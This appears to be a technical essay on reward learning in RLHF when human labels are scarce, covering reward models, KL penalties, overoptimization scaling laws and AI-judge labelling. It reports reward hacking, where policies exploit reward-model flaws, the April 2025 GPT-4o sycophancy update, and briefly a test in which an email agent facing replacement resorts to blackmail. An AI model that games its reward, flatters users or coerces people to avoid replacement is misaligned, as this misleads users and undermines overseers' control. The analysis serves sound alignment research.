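# Reward Learning When Human Labels Are a Tiny Fraction of the Training Signal

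## How a few human labels become most of the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare a limited number of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on those predictions. Developers use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an answer helps the person who asked or whether a summary leaves out the important part.

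Most of the reward in such training therefore comes from a model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They collected 5,000 human choices and then trained on two million outputs, almost none of which a person saw. Developers have since reduced the human role further, first by having other language models label outputs and more recently by having the model in training judge its own answers. How much a developer can still rely on after that depends on the details of the pipeline, which are easiest to see by following a single judgment through it.

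### The path of one comparison

Suppose a person reads an article and two summaries of it, A and B, and picks A. That choice is one human label. Both summaries come from the *policy*, the model being trained, which assigns probabilities to outputs. The *human-labelled set* consists of the outputs or pairs of outputs that people have judged. Labellers compare outputs instead of scoring them because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler and colleagues found early on. They also found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

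The developer then fits a *reward model*, a model trained to predict how highly a human would rate an output. It takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a number, r(x, y). The person gave a choice and the model returns numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical formula for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

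Equal scores give each summary a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the leader 73%, two points 88%, three points 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the choices people made, and the quantity to minimize is −log P(chosen beats rejected), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as the standard loss for pairs. Say the reward model starts out with summary A ahead by 0.2. It then gives the person's choice a probability of 55%, for a loss of 0.60. An update that widens the lead to 1 brings the loss down to 0.31. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly moves it at all. (Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four outputs, to get more out of each reading of the prompt. The formula stretches to fit: each option's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of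 that quantity over all four.)

The formula has two limitations that matter later. First, it depends only on differences between scores, so the scale has no natural zero, and Ziegler and colleagues had to normalize their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Second, it assumes a single scale for everyone. If half the labellers love short summaries and the other half hate them, the fitted difference is about zero, the same as if none of them had a preference about length.

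Some newer reward models, called *generative* reward models, reason in text before they score. NVIDIA built one for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open language model. This reward model writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for the distance between each of these three numbers and its value in the labelled data. Such models don't use Bradley–Terry, but they still learn human preferences from labelled examples.

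Now the policy trains. It produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of outputs that scored well. Left alone, this would drag the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. So the developer subtracts a penalty for leaving the starting point:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here π is the policy, ρ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An output that has become 150 times more likely than it was at the start receives a penalty of about 5β, since the natural logarithm of 150 is about 5. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the policy's outputs, is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point. It is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Ziegler and colleagues used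 the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labellers had not been judging.

How much protection this penalty gives depends heavily on β. The policy that maximizes the combined reward gives each output a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If the reward model overrates an output by one point, the policy makes that output e^(1/β) times too likely relative to correctly scored ones. This factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Practice varies. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty no longer measured distance from the original model.

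The *proxy reward* is the learned reward that training maximizes. The *gold reward* is the judgment one really wants. Nobody can observe it on millions of outputs, so in experiments researchers usually use a large fixed model in place of people and treat its scores as the gold reward. *Overoptimization* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

Labellers' choices can differ from the gold reward. Ziegler and colleagues also trained summarizers on 60,000 human comparisons, and the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries even to human-written reference summaries. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick sign of accuracy.

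### Random labels and requested labels

The problem of learning from scarce rewards is older than RLHF for language models. In a series of blog posts in 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described it as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which a learner has to do well in every episode but sees its reward in only a few. Those few are either a random sample or episodes where the learner asks for a label. A request for a human label on a chosen output or pair is called a *query*. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how the policy does on average. The learner can learn more per label from well-chosen queries, but the labelled episodes then no longer represent the policy's ordinary behaviour.

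Christiano's essay *Efficient feedback*, on the reference site Arbital, describes much of the later pipeline. He proposed training an evaluator to predict human ratings and training the question-answering system on those predictions, while both keep learning. He saw an advantage in comparisons over absolute scores, because the standard can rise as the system improves, whereas scores would need constant readjustment. He also noted a problem that remains today, which is that the system's answers change during training, so people have to keep supplying new feedback. Experiments in 2017 applied the scheme to video games and simulated robots, and Ziegler and colleagues then applied it to language.

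### Three kinds of dilution

The *human share* is the number of human labels divided by the total number of reward judgments used in training. It can fall for three different reasons.

The most familiar way is to have one reward model score many more outputs than people labelled. NVIDIA trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano on HelpSteer3, part of a public collection of about 140,000 human votes between chatbots, and some synthetic safety data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports just over 40,000 human-annotated samples in HelpSteer3. In each step of policy training, Nemotron 3 Nano wrote 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. Comparing every pair of answers would have taken 120 comparisons per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with its neighbour, which takes 16. That still made 2,048 comparisons per step, so after twenty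 steps the reward model had made more comparisons than HelpSteer3 contains. NVIDIA later reused the same human preference sets for a different model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), this time comparing all pairs of answers.

A second kind of dilution replaces human labellers with an *AI judge*, a language model prompted or trained to label or score outputs. The motive is mostly to save money. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the cost of a human comparison at $2 to $5, and that of an AI judge at a tenth as much. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers for helpfulness. It ran each comparison four times with the answers in random order, averaged the verdicts, and kept only pairs with a clear difference. The resulting 66,000 pairs, none of them judged by a human, trained the helpfulness reward model. This reward model extrapolates from the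 AI judge's verdicts, which are based on whatever the judge learned about people.

In the third case, the policy's own answers supply the labels. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. Taking the majority of six votes raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 87.0 to 89.6. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen 3.6-27B a written specification of good behaviour and had it invent moral dilemmas, write grading rubrics for them, answer the dilemmas and grade its own answers. For one version of the training, the model wrote 16 candidate answers to each of 14,274 prompts. Checking every answer against the eight sections of the specification takes about 1.8 million yes-or-no verdicts and no human labels.

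In a test where an email agent about to be replaced can resort to blackmail or worse, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. The test was very different from the training tasks, so the improvement reflects more than a judge giving high scores to the same behaviour it rewarded in training.

I would not rank these three by how much of the training signal comes from human labels, because that share does not show what kind of error each allows.

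A reward model makes extrapolation errors when it scores unfamiliar outputs, but it was trained on people's choices, and more human labels would improve it. An AI judge's systematic preferences carry over into its labels, and collecting more of those labels will not average the preferences out. When the policy judges its own outputs, it is likely to miss any flaw it could not recognize while writing.

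### Counting labels and counting information

The 2019 style experiments used 5,000 human choices and two million scored outputs, so the human share was 5,000 / 2,005,000, or about 0.25%. If Ziegler and colleagues had trained for twice as long, the share would have dropped to about 0.12%, even though the reward model would have been trained on the same human choices. If an AI judge had made 4,500 of the 5,000 choices, the share would have dropped to about 0.025%, and most of the evidence about people's preferences would have been lost. The share also depends on the unit counted. Each choice covered four outputs, so counting outputs instead of choices gives 20,000 / 2,020,000, or about 1%.

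All the evidence about human taste in the two million scores comes from the 5,000 human choices and the pretrained language model. The scores only spread that evidence over more text. The human choices make up a quarter of one percent of the labels, but they are the only source of new information about what people want.

Human labels also vary widely in how much information they carry. A choice among four options can convey at most two bits. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on sentiment and on one of the summarization tasks, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on the summaries. If the disagreements were spread evenly over the remaining options, one researcher's choice conveys about 0.4 bits about another's, and a hired labeller's choice on sentiment conveys about 0.06 bits about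 a researcher's. These figures are rough, and averaging over many labels recovers much of the lost information, but a single choice can convey very little. Collecting more choices of the same kind may not help. In the sentiment task, people preferred the policy trained on 20,000 choices to the one trained on 5,000 only 52% of the time.

Other kinds of human input carry more information than a label. The training set for *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for training reward models on human critiques, has 60,000 labelled pairs, of which 12,000 also come with critiques derived from human ones. Counting labels gives a pair the same weight whether or not it has a critique. Zhang and colleagues used no human labels, but their specification, which they adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, brought a good deal of human intention into the training. The specification was not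 enough by itself, since rewarding the model only for following it raised the model's harm score on a test of harmful tool use from 22.6 to 26.7. The score fell to about 15 only when they also used the task-specific rubrics.

### What the laboratories disclose

Outsiders can rarely work out how much of a deployed model's training signal came from human labels. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Technical reports give partial information.

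NVIDIA discloses the most. It names the datasets used in RLHF for Nemotron 3 Nano but doesn't give the human share. HelpSteer3 alone would supply 40,000 human labels, and adding the entire public vote collection would bring the total to about 180,000. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps with 2,048 comparisons each, the human share would be between 2% and 8%. That range covers only the RLHF stage. Most of the reinforcement learning in these models uses rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, and counting those judgments too would lower the human share. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained on 21 environments and 37 datasets, and added "some more recently collected human preference data" to the reward model's training set without saying how much.

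In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA observed that larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller or less capable. NVIDIA responded by training a larger reward model on more data. Its description of this step does not break the data down into human and synthetic labels, so it is unclear whether the fix relied on more human labels or on a reward model that extrapolates better from them.

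DeepSeek has moved further from human labels. Besides the 66,000 AI-labelled pairs, DeepSeek-R1 had a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. The dataset's description does not make clear whether people or models marked the responses. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that more steps with them may lead to *reward hacking*, in which the policy finds ways to score well without doing well. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it dropped conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks. The policy now also serves as the generative reward model, and DeepSeek trains its ability to judge responses alongside its ability to produce them, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". DeepSeek gives no number with that phrase, which could mean five hundred annotations or fifty thousand,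 and those would call for very different levels of trust.

### Five requirements

A method for training on few human labels can score well on a benchmark and still be unsafe to rely on. Five requirements let us compare methods more exactly.

1. AI labels should not make the result worse than the human labels alone would. A developer with 1,000 human labels and 100,000 AI labels can always throw the AI labels away, so a method that does worse than that has negative value. One way to meet the requirement is *debiasing*, which means using a few human labels to estimate and subtract an AI judge's systematic error. If the judge scores long answers half a point higher than people do, the correction takes the half point off.

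2. Error should shrink as human labels come in. If the thousandth human label leaves the error where the hundredth left it, the bias of the AI labels has probably set a floor, and further spending on people is wasted under that method.

3. Uncertainty should rise away from the human-labelled set. *Coverage* is the degree to which that set contains outputs like those the trained policy will produce. Where coverage is poor, a sound method reports high *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty due to missing data, which more labels would reduce. A common estimate of it is *ensemble disagreement*, the spread of scores that several separately trained reward models give the same output. Training can then apply *pessimism*, scoring an output by a low estimate of its reward instead of the average estimate. All of this fails if the reward models are confidently wrong together.

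4. Training should stop before the gold reward falls. The proxy reward cannot give the signal, because during overoptimization it is still going up. The developer needs some other evidence, such as fresh human judgments of the current policy's outputs, or a limit on KL divergence that earlier runs have justified.

5. New human labels should be able to overrule the models. Suppose people judge 200 recent outputs and consistently reject a style that the AI judge likes. Pooled with 100,000 AI labels and weighted equally, those 200 make up 0.2% of the data, and the reward may barely move. A sound method gives them enough weight to change the reward for that style, and for similar outputs that nobody has labelled yet.

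## How far a policy can be optimized on a given number of labels

Training on a learned reward usually improves outputs for a while and then makes them worse. The turning point matters more when human labels are scarce, because a reward model trained on little data has more errors for the policy to exploit. Researchers have measured this rise and fall since 2020. A formula for how far a policy can be optimized on a given number of labels appeared only in September 2026, and the evidence for it is much narrower.

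### Past the peak

The clearest evidence from real people comes from summaries of Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained a series of policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries written by the original posters. The policies improved under a strong penalty. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted further improvement but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with labellers' choices.

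This can happen without training the policy. In *best-of-n* sampling, the developer draws n outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the highest-scoring answer was "A sponge". With thirty, it was a sentence about stirring liquids, and with a hundred, a description of a tornado. Each extra draw is another chance for the reward model to score an output too highly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

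Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on the human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on the same Reddit task, with GPT-4 judging quality, and found the same rise and fall in quality. Under loose KL constraints, the policies often peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data.

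An imperfect proxy does not always cause a fall, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Errors cause a fall when they favour the outputs that optimization is already moving towards.

It also helps a developer searching for the peak to know that there is only one. Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove that, for any bounded gold reward, the gold reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. This doesn't hold for every bounded gold reward. Suppose the good outputs sit in two bands of proxy score, one between the 65th and 75th percentiles and the other in the top 0.1%. The chance of selecting a good output then rises from 10% at n = 1 to 15% at n = 3, falls to 2% at n = 20, and rises again to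 63% by n = 1,000. The theorem does hold when the gold reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, which is the most important case in practice.

### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured how the gold reward, which stands in for the true reward, rises and then falls as a policy is optimized against a proxy. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

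They describe the gold reward with two simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The constant α sets how quickly the gold reward rises and β how strongly it bends down. Both depend on the proxy and on the method of optimization. The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and loses its whole gain at 2.7 times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. (It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the start, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.)

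Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and the curve still fitted when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this extended the range from about 6 to 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues also suggest what the two constants mean. If a proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, some of the optimization selects outputs whose noise happens to be high. When the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. They associate this kind of loss with α. They think the gold reward falls mostly because the policy reaches outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the link between the two rewards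 weakens, and they associate that loss with β.

They also found that, in their reinforcement-learning runs, the gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the KL penalty, so the penalty only acted as early stopping. They warn that this could depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve similar effects, about ten times as much according to Lambert in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. A KL budget of 5 nats therefore means little unless you know which optimization method was used.

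Experiments of this kind measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any further gap between the gold model and people. Out of 30,000 answers sampled for the riddle, the one the proxy scored highest was about potholes, and the gold model scored it slightly above "A sponge".

### What fewer comparisons did

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons while keeping the proxy at 12 million parameters. More comparisons gave a higher gold reward and less overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged a loss of 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

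α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Gao and colleagues report only that scaling with the amount of data is "not as cleanly described", and they don't explain why. Their results suggest two reasons. First, any curve that crosses the threshold near 2,000 comparisons bends there. Second, above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster with more data, but the plots of α and β against data size average over models of different sizes.

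The summarization study had already found signs of slow growth. Between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. But accuracy on a fixed test set is a different measure from gold reward after optimization, and the study did not measure how the peak in gold reward changed with the number of labels.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

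Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the question that Gao and colleagues left open. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the gain Δ over the starting policy satisfies

Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. There is a very large stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, each response is usable with probability p, independently of the others. When p is large, prompts share many usable responses, so a comparison made for one prompt often helps with another. The starting policy picks among usable responses without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can use the comparisons to choose, and Δ is how far its average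 reward exceeds μ.

The formula takes the lower of two limits, one set by the KL budget and the other by the data. Each limit has its own short proof.

The KL half uses a standard inequality. When a policy moves by K nats, the new average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Take f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the starting policy R is normally distributed, so the logarithm is t²σ²/2. The inequality becomes tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

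Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The square root comes from the thin tail of the normal distribution. Moving from the best 1 in 100 responses to the best 1 in 10,000 doubles the KL divergence from 4.6 to 9.2 nats but raises the average reward only from about 2.7σ to 4.0σ.

The data half starts by counting. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses. Since rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about a response that nobody compared, and its expected reward stays at μ. All of the gain must come from compared responses that are usable for the current prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of those. Now be as generous as possible and let the policy know their exact rewards. It still cannot do better than to take the best of them, or to settle for μ if all are below average. Let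 Z be the gain from that choice. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over the usable compared responses, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the minimum is σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

The proof assumes the learner is given the exact rewards of the responses in the labeled pairs, so the ceiling also applies to noisy labels and to any method of fitting a reward model. But it holds only if the pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of which responses the prompt will make usable.

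Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get near the ceiling if the comparisons are well arranged. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking. The gain is then at least a constant times σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}), provided p√(2M) is at least 4. For very large M and K, this is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. Choosing each pair based on earlier answers, instead of comparing every pair, would rank many more responses for the same M.

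The theorem's ceiling on gold reward is flat beyond K = log(1 + 2pM), so additional KL brings no gain, but the theorem does not show the gold reward falling. The proxy in the construction gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so responses nobody compared score exactly μ, and optimizing this proxy harder never lowers the gold reward on average. Real reward models give some unfamiliar outputs very high scores, which is why people try to detect such outputs with ensembles. Experiments show that additional KL can lower the gold reward when a policy is optimized against such models.

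### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter model and paired them, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any n.

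The peak gain grew in line with √(log M). This form explained 97–99% of the variation across proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons with noiseless labels, and 95–96% when random errors flipped about a third of the labels. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted far worse, explaining 57% and 80% of the variation for the smallest proxy. The results were similar when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which reweights sampled responses to imitate ideal KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

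I trust the slow growth more than the exact square-root form. Log M fits nearly as well as its square root for the smallest proxy without noise (99.0% against 99.2%), and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two fits are close because log M only runs from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range its square root is almost linear in log M. The square root does fit the two larger proxies better, though, by a statistically significant margin.

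The percentages also make the theory seem to match the experiment more closely than it does. In the theory, a policy can gain only by choosing responses that appeared in the comparisons. The test prompts and their responses were new, so all the measured gain came from the reward model's ability to generalize, which the theory represents only crudely through p. The gold rewards were not quite normally distributed either, and were skewed towards low scores on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

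The experiment increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The dataset with 3,000 comparisons covered only ten prompts, whereas a developer with 3,000 human labels would normally spread them over many more. The number of training updates also grew with the data, from one at 600 comparisons to 500 at 300,000. Gao and colleagues found that repeated passes over the data didn't help, which suggests that the extra updates were not the main cause, but their models were much older and smaller.

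### A hundred times fewer labels

Suppose p = 0.01, so that one response in a hundred carries over to a given prompt. This value is illustrative, since nobody has measured p for a real dataset. With M = 300,000, 1 + 2pM is 6,001 and its natural logarithm is 8.7. A policy can therefore use up to 8.7 nats of KL divergence, and its gain cannot exceed √(2 × 8.7) = 4.2 standard deviations. With M = 3,000, 1 + 2pM is 61, and the limits fall to 4.1 nats and 2.9 standard deviations.

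| Comparisons (M) | Useful KL budget | Ceiling on gain | Best-of-n draws at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.9 nats | 2.0σ | about 18 |
| 3,000 | 4.1 nats | 2.9σ | about 165 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 nats | 3.6σ | about 1,600 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ | about 16,000 |

Removing 99% of the labels lowers the ceiling by less than a third. This is encouraging, but a policy may not reach the ceiling. At p = 0.01, the guarantee that it can get close requires at least 80,000 comparisons, which only the last row of the table has. The KL budget also shrinks much faster than the ceiling. If someone cuts the labels from 300,000 to 3,000 and still optimizes to 8.7 nats, more than half of that KL divergence brings no further gain in theory and, experience suggests, makes the policy worse.

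The last column shows that once pM is well above 1, the useful number of best-of-n draws is roughly proportional to the number of comparisons.

### Setting the budget by human labels

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM), where M counts comparisons labelled by the gold reward. In a real pipeline most judgments come from models, and the natural reading is that M should count only human labels. A developer would then set the budget by the logarithm of the human label count and ignore the volume of model-made reward. This is an inference from the theorem. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no policies, and they fitted the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs.

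Since p is unknown, the rule is easiest to apply as a correction to an earlier run:

new budget = old budget + log(new human labels / old human labels)

Suppose best-of-n on a reward model trained on 50,000 human comparisons peaked at 5 nats, or about 400 draws. For a similar task with 5,000 comparisons, the rule subtracts log 10 = 2.3 and gives 2.7 nats, or about 40 draws. Counting model-made scores as labels would make the budget far too large. In the 2019 style experiments, which had 5,000 human choices and two million scored outputs, it would have added 6 nats.

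There is a good argument for not counting the reward model's scores as labels. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats everything a designer communicates about the true reward as a message. The proxy depends on the true reward only through that message, so it cannot hold more information about the true reward than the message has bits. Five thousand two-way choices carry at most 5,000 bits, however many outputs the resulting reward model scores. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions and however few the bits, there is a proxy that can be optimized to a limited extent to get a better policy than one chosen with no information, so a small set of human labels calls for a small optimization budget rather than none.

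The argument is weaker for an AI judge. A judge trained on a vast amount of human writing has learned from it what people like, so its labels can carry evidence that is missing from the human-labelled set. The rule is therefore too cautious for a good judge, but about right for one with a systematic bias, because extra labels do not remove the bias.

The rule for how many nats a given number of labels allows has some independent support. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can overoptimize once n passes a critical value. It also shows that any method of selecting outputs with a flawed reward model can, in the worst case, fall short of a target policy by at least ¼·√(C·ε²). Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs, and C measures how rarely the starting policy produces what the target policy would.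 For a target that keeps only the best 1 in 100 outputs, C is 100 and the KL divergence is log 100 = 4.6 nats. If ε is 0.1, the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.25. Keeping the same worst-case bound for the best 1 in 10,000 requires a squared error a hundred times smaller. If squared error falls in proportion to 1/M, which is typical of simple statistical models but not assured for neural networks, this takes a hundred times as many labels and allows another 4.6 nats, the same increase as under the rule.

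The peak can move even when the labels are held fixed. Gao and colleagues used the same 90,000 comparisons for proxies of every size, and larger proxies reached higher peaks. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found even more variation in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, which used AI judges as the reward. They trained a gold judge on 21,000 pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes, had it label about 22,000 more pairs, and trained smaller judges on those labels to reward policies that wrote stories. With one 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of the recorded training, around step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. The gold judge's rating of the 4-billion-parameter policy rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542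 that a policy reached with an untrained judge.

The judges' accuracy also did not predict which would make the best reward. Training with a judge that agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than training with a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. The number of labels is at most one of the factors that determine the peak, and the correction formula makes sense only when the reward model, the policy and the training method stay roughly the same.

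Raychev and colleagues also found evidence that a KL budget can be too small. When they loosened the KL constraint fifty-fold, the policy's peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, while the recorded KL divergence stayed below 1 nat throughout. With p = 0.01, the formula would allow about 6 nats for that many labels, so the result doesn't contradict the rule, but a developer who had stopped at a tenth of a nat would have missed most of the improvement. Some of the improvement may be illusory, because in one pairing that the gold judge rated highly, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

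The ceiling σ√(2K) applies to any policy, but much of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect the reward. If reinforcement learning needs ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n for the same gain in reward, the 4.1 nats in the table might correspond to about 40, and a correction of 2.3 nats might have to be 23. Nobody has measured whether the correction scales this way. Until someone does, a developer should take the starting KL budget from earlier runs with the same training method and check it against new human judgments during training.

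The rule also needs a minimum number of labels. The formula gives a positive budget for any number of labels, even a few hundred, but Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000. Newer reward models start from better pretrained models and may need fewer. A developer can check directly whether the reward model predicts held-out human choices better than chance. If it doesn't, optimizing against it makes no sense.

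Finally, the formula assumes that labels measure the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they wrote, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert writes that the update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards during reinforcement learning. Offline tests looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, though some expert testers felt something was off. The ratings were human labels, and ChatGPT's users could supply so many of them that a limit based only on the number of labels would have allowed a great deal of optimization.

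## Combining a small human-labelled set with many AI labels

A KL budget that counts only human labels leaves out the AI labels that most developers also have. The value of AI labels depends on how the developer uses them. The developer can treat them as human labels, let the reward model label new pairs and keep only its confident labels, or debias the AI labels by subtracting the judge's estimated error. Only debiasing comes with a guarantee, though a modest one.

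### Treating AI labels as human labels

The best-known comparison is Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), which compared policies trained on human preferences with policies trained on labels from the company's PaLM 2 Large language model. On summaries, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels 73%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two summarizers directly, they preferred each equally often. On a third task, raters judged 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model.

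Lee and colleagues also tried combining human and AI labels and saw no improvement over human labels alone. They thought other training setups might do better, but the result is some evidence against the expectation that a pooled dataset will outperform both its parts.

A much weaker labeller also did well. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a model with only 125 million parameters. They trained it on half of a set of 100,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers, had it label the other half, and trained larger policies on its labels with DPO. The small model agreed with the human labels only 60.6% of the time. Yet a policy with 1.3 billion parameters reached a gold reward of 4.84 on its labels, against 4.63 on human labels for the same pairs. Labels from GPT-4 gave 4.52. When the small model learned from only a sixteenth of the human comparisons,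 its labels gave 4.31 and human labels 4.37. (By Tao and Li's description, the policy with human labels had nearly twice as many of them in that last test as in the main one, and it still scored lower, so gaps of this size may not mean much.)

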